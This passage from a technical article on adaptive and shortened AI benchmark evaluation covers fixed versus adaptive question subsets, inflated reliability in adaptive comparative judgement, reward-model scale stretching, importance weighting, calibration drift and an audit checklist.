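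The comparison leaves out the answers needed for calibration. With 100 questions, the version that models several abilities was about as accurate as 180 random questions, which saves 80 questions per run. Calibrating on 287 full runs takes about 149,000 answers, so a team that had to collect them itself would need almost 1,900 shortened runs to save as many answers as it had used. Meta's developers had already done the full runs for other reasons.

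### Why the team deployed fixed subsets

Despite these results, the team deployed the subsets sorted by difficulty, in sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. At 200 questions, the sorted subset is 0.37 points less accurate than the best adaptive version.

One reason was that Meta's evaluation system runs questions in parallel, whereas an adaptive test runs them one after another. Suppose a question takes two minutes and the system can run 20 at once. A fixed set of 200 questions then takes 20 minutes, but 200 questions chosen one at a time take almost seven hours. Choosing them in batches of 20 would remove most of this delay, with some loss of precision. The system would still have to store and update an ability estimate for each run.

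Fixed subsets also help developers find out what went wrong, because both versions of the agent answer the same questions and developers can see which answers changed. With adaptive testing, the questions where the new version got worse may not have been in the earlier version's test.

The researchers then applied the same subsets, without recalibrating, to 299 runs from five other families of agents. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random choice. But in one family of 51 runs, the 200-question subset ranked the runs less accurately than random questions did. The researchers did not test whether adaptive testing transfers, so these results support fixed subsets over random choice but not over adaptive testing. Nor did they measure how often a shortened test misses a real decline in performance, which may matter more to developers than the average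 error.

### When adaptive comparisons look too reliable

Meta's researchers could check every method against full runs, but a team without full runs has to rely on the statistics that the adaptive procedure produces, which can be too optimistic.

The best-documented case is adaptive comparative judgement, a way of marking in which examiners see two pieces of student work at a time and say which is better. The procedure chooses pairs that seem close in quality, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a British trial in which 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of about 350 design portfolios. The scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67. The share of variation that is not due to error is therefore

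reliability = 1 − (0.67/3)² = 0.95

This is very high for a school examination, but Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive selection can produce reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data, which contain no real differences to measure. Similar doubts soon arose in practice, when two teams of judges ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reported reliability was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64.

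Suppose five essays are equally good, so that either essay in a pair is equally likely to win. The procedure ranks them by their early wins and from then on compares only neighbours. Essays that won early by luck end up at the top, and those wins stay in the data. If each essay has beaten the one below it in three of four comparisons, the model estimates each gap as ln 3, or 1.1. The gaps between the first essay and the last add up to 4.4, so the model predicts that the first would beat the last 99 per cent of the time. It would actually win half the time, but the procedure never compares those two essays. Random pairing would compare them and so reduce the estimated gap.

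Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, add that the fitted scores depend only on which pairs the judges compared and which item won each comparison, whether or not the selection was adaptive. Standard software therefore gives no warning of the bias, which arises because adaptive selection more often produces data that lead to extreme scores.

The reanalysis used data from an experiment in which examiners compared the same 150 English essays in adaptive pairs and in random pairs, with about 14 judgements per essay under each method. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores. A penalty is a term that pulls extreme scores towards the middle.

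| Estimation | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally reported | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| The usual penalty | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Pairwise penalty, weaker | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Pairwise penalty, stronger | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Adaptive pairing roughly tripled the standard deviation of the scores, from 1.52 to 4.65. If every score had a standard error of 0.8, that increase would raise the apparent reliability from 0.72 to 0.97.

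The pairwise penalty works best because it adds a tiny fraction of a win in each direction to every possible pair, including pairs that nobody compared. The right strength for the penalty depends on how adaptive the selection was, so Hamilton and Tawn prefer to correct the scores by simulation. They treat the estimated scores as true, simulate the whole assessment many times with the same selection rule, and measure how far the new estimates overshoot. If an essay has a score of 3.0 and its simulated estimates average 3.8, the bias is 0.8 and the corrected score is 2.2. In their tests, this correction removed nearly all the bias. They could not apply it to the 150 essays because the exact selection rule was unavailable, which is another reason for evaluators to publish theirs.

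Researchers at the software company behind the original procedure recommended a simpler remedy, which was to use pairs at least 1.5 units apart, instead of the original 0.67, and to complete at least 15 rounds of judging before trusting the reliability figure. A pair 1.5 units apart provides about 60 per cent of the information of an even match, so the remedy gives up much of the efficiency adaptive pairing was meant to provide. Bramley accepted the solution but asked Kimbell, "is adaptivity worth it?"

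The evidence that adaptive selection helps is mixed. In the company's simulations with expert judges, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability about ten rounds earlier than random pairing. In the simulations in *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement*, adaptive pairing produced smaller standard errors but similar ranking accuracy.

### Consequences for model rankings and reward models

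Researchers measured this inflation on student work, so its size in AI evaluation is uncertain. It arises only when each item gets few comparisons and most pairs are closely matched. A leaderboard such as Arena collects thousands of votes per model, so the inflation there should be small. The risk is greater when a developer ranks dozens of model versions with 10 or 20 comparisons each. Such a ranking could show wide, apparently reliable gaps between versions that hardly differ.

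Preference data for reward models are even sparser, since people may see each output only once. Shared features limit the problem, because comparing one pair of outputs also provides information about others. If the rewards are still stretched, the outputs stay in the same order, so a developer who only picks the highest-scoring one is unaffected. But the rewards will make people's preferences look stronger than they are, which matters when training balances the reward against a penalty for changing the language model too much.

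A developer can detect stretching by testing the reward model on a random set of pairs held out of training. Suppose the model gives its favoured output a 90 per cent chance of being chosen in some of these pairs, but people choose it in only 75 per cent of them. The predicted reward difference is ln 9, or about 2.2, while people's choices imply a difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, so the reward scale for these pairs is twice as wide as it should be. Testing on pairs chosen by the selection rule would not show how the model performs on typical outputs.

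### Errors that item response models hide

Adaptive tests of a single ability can also appear more precise than they are. Suppose 100 items all have a true discrimination of 1, and calibration estimates each with a standard error of 0.2. The ten highest estimates will average about 1.35 by chance alone. The procedure tends to select those ten items and, because information depends on squared discrimination, overestimates their information by about 80 per cent. The reported standard error is then about a quarter too small. Psychometricians call this capitalisation on chance, and a larger calibration sample reduces it.

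Benton (2021), in *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception*, used answers from 159 British school examinations, each taken by at least 5,000 students, to simulate tests of half the length. He judged these tests by the reliability that the item response model reported and by how well their scores predicted the same students' results in other examinations. He found a gap between the two measures even with these large samples. The table converts both measures into the length of a randomly shortened test of equal quality, as a share of the full examination.

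| Half-length test | Judged by reliability | Judged by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 81% | 69% |
| Fixed, most informative items | 71% | 66% |
| Random items | 51% | 50% |

The adaptive test led the fixed one by 10 percentage points when judged by reliability, but by only 3 when judged by prediction. The gap between these two leads nearly disappeared when Benton repeated the exercise with simulated answers that fitted the item response model exactly, so the model's imperfect fit to real students must explain it. Yet almost all the examinations had passed the usual checks of fit. Benton suspects that selecting items also slightly changes what the test measures. Choosing informative items was still clearly better than choosing at random, and most of that benefit did not require adapting the test to each student.

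A simulation based on the calibrated model would therefore have exaggerated the advantage of adaptive testing. Developers should test the procedure on real answers and judge it against a measure that doesn't depend on the model, such as the full-benchmark score.

### Correcting for uneven selection

If a procedure selects items with unequal but known probabilities, an evaluator can weight each answer by 1 divided by its item's probability of selection. An item with a 50 per cent chance of selection then represents two items in the bank. Ling and colleagues list several recent evaluation methods that use such weights.

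Suppose a benchmark has 20 medium items and 80 easy ones. The procedure runs ten of each, chosen at random within each group, so a medium item has a 50 per cent chance of selection and an easy one 12.5 per cent. The model passes five medium items and nine easy ones. Its raw score is 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. With weights of 2 and 8, the estimated number of passes in the whole benchmark is

5 × 2 + 9 × 8 = 82

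The estimated full-benchmark score is therefore 82 per cent. This correction needs no item response model, so errors in calibration do not bias it.

The drawback is extra variance when the selection is very uneven. The next table shows the estimate's approximate standard error for three ways to run 20 items, assuming the model's true pass rates are 50 and 90 per cent.

| Medium items run | Easy items run | Weight of each easy answer | Standard error, points |
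|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 (simple random sample) | About 16 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 18 | 2 | 40 | 17 |

In the last row, one easy item moves the estimate by 40 points. Weighting prediction errors instead of raw answers reduces the variance if the predictions are good, but rare items still get large weights.

Weighting fails if some items have no chance of selection, because no weighting of the other answers can make them represent those items. Under maximum-information selection, every item except the most informative one has zero probability of selection at each step. The random choice in ATLAS does not solve this, since it picks only from the five most informative items.

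An evaluator can give every item a chance of being selected by choosing, for example, one item in five at random from those left in the bank. But with 1,000 items left, any item other than the adaptive choice would have only a 1 in 5,000 chance at a given step, which leads to very large weights. It is usually simpler to draw a separate random sample before the test starts and use it to check or correct the score. Those answers can also contribute to the ability estimate. For a reward model, a separate random sample of preference queries serves the same purpose.

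### Calibration drift

Calibration gets out of date as models change. If every item becomes easier by the same amount, the ability estimate rises, as it should. Problems arise when only some items change, for example because a new tool makes arithmetic easy but does not help with reading. The old difficulties then put the items in the wrong order, and both selection and score prediction get worse.

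Li and colleagues tested ATLAS for drift on the science questions of ARC. In one test, they calibrated the items on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and evaluated 322 later ones. In the other, they calibrated the items on 3,296 models outside the Mixtral family and evaluated all 321 Mixtral models, which send each input through only part of the network. The table gives average errors under the strictest stopping rule.

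| Models tested | Error in ability | Error in full-benchmark score, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of all models | 0.084 | 3.2 |
| Mixtral family | 0.091 | 4.4 |
| Released later | 0.126 | 4.4 |

The unfamiliar architecture hardly affected the ability estimates, and under the two looser stopping rules the errors were slightly smaller than for the random tenth. Newer models were harder to measure, with ability errors about 50% larger. Li and colleagues call the calibration reasonably transferable, which is fair for a rough ranking, but an extra error of 1.2 points matters if two models are 2 points apart. Results from one benchmark and models from around 2024 are also weak evidence about current models.

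The percentage correct on a random sample does not depend on calibration, so drift cannot bias it. Ling and colleagues note that random sampling can remain competitive when new models differ greatly from the earlier ones.

Drift was slow at Meta, where subsets of 200 questions calibrated on a single day's 14 runs had an error of 1.41 points on the later runs, compared with 1.40 for subsets based on all four weeks. The agent was fairly mature, and sorting questions by difficulty needs less precise calibration than estimating several abilities. The researchers still recommend recalibrating after major changes to the models, prompts or tools, or when results on individual questions shift for some time. They also advise running the full benchmark periodically to measure the short version's error.

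### An audit before and after deployment

A team can do most of an audit by replaying recorded answers from full runs, which takes little computing. The order of the checks matters because a procedure that fails the first two does not need the others.

1. Compare the procedure with simple baselines at the number of items the team actually plans to use. These should include random items and a fixed subset sorted by difficulty, both with the same scoring method as the adaptive test. Otherwise a gain from better scoring may look like a gain from better selection.
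2. Measure the errors on full runs that are newer than the calibration data, and on at least one model family that the calibration left out. The team should compare the methods run by run. If the difference in error between two methods varies by 1.5 points from run to run, 30 runs give the average difference a standard error of about 0.3, too much to detect a gain of 0.4.
3. Count the items each model received in every domain, and calculate the score error for each domain separately. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall score.
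4. Report the highest exposure rate and the share of the bank that was never used, not just the average exposure rate.
5. Compare the test overlap with its minimum, the test length divided by the size of the bank.
6. Repeat the test on the same model with different random choices and fresh answers. If the reported standard error is 0.3, two ability estimates should typically differ by about 0.4. Larger differences mean that the standard error is too small. Small ones do not prove that it is right, because both tests may share the same calibration errors.
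7. Add the constraints one at a time and record the error after each. If a content quota raises the error from 1.0 to 1.1 points and an exposure cap raises it to 1.6, the team should first look for a looser cap or more items. The effect of a constraint can depend on the others, so it is worth removing each one from the complete set as well.

For preference queries, the team should compare a reward model trained on adaptively selected pairs with a baseline trained on the same number of randomly chosen pairs, and test both on a random set of new human choices. The team should also compare them at equal annotator time, because selected pairs may take longer to judge.

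The team should decide by comparing adaptive selection with a fixed subset while every constraint is switched on. If the fixed subset is about as accurate on the newest full runs, the team should use it. How close the accuracy must be depends on the decision at stake. A team that blocks a release only when the score falls by 3 points gains little from cutting the average error from 1.4 to 1.0. Meta's choice shows that easier diagnosis and parallel runs can justify a fixed subset even when it is measurably less accurate.

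The team should return to random selection if, on new models, the adaptive test has a larger error than a random sample of the same size, as the one-ability version did at Meta with 20 questions. A fixed subset may not help, because it often depends on the same outdated calibration. Random selection is also better if the domain errors reveal weaknesses that the adaptive test missed, or if the team cannot recalibrate as often as its models change. For reward learning, the team should return to random queries if selected queries do not lead to better predictions of new human choices for the same annotator time.
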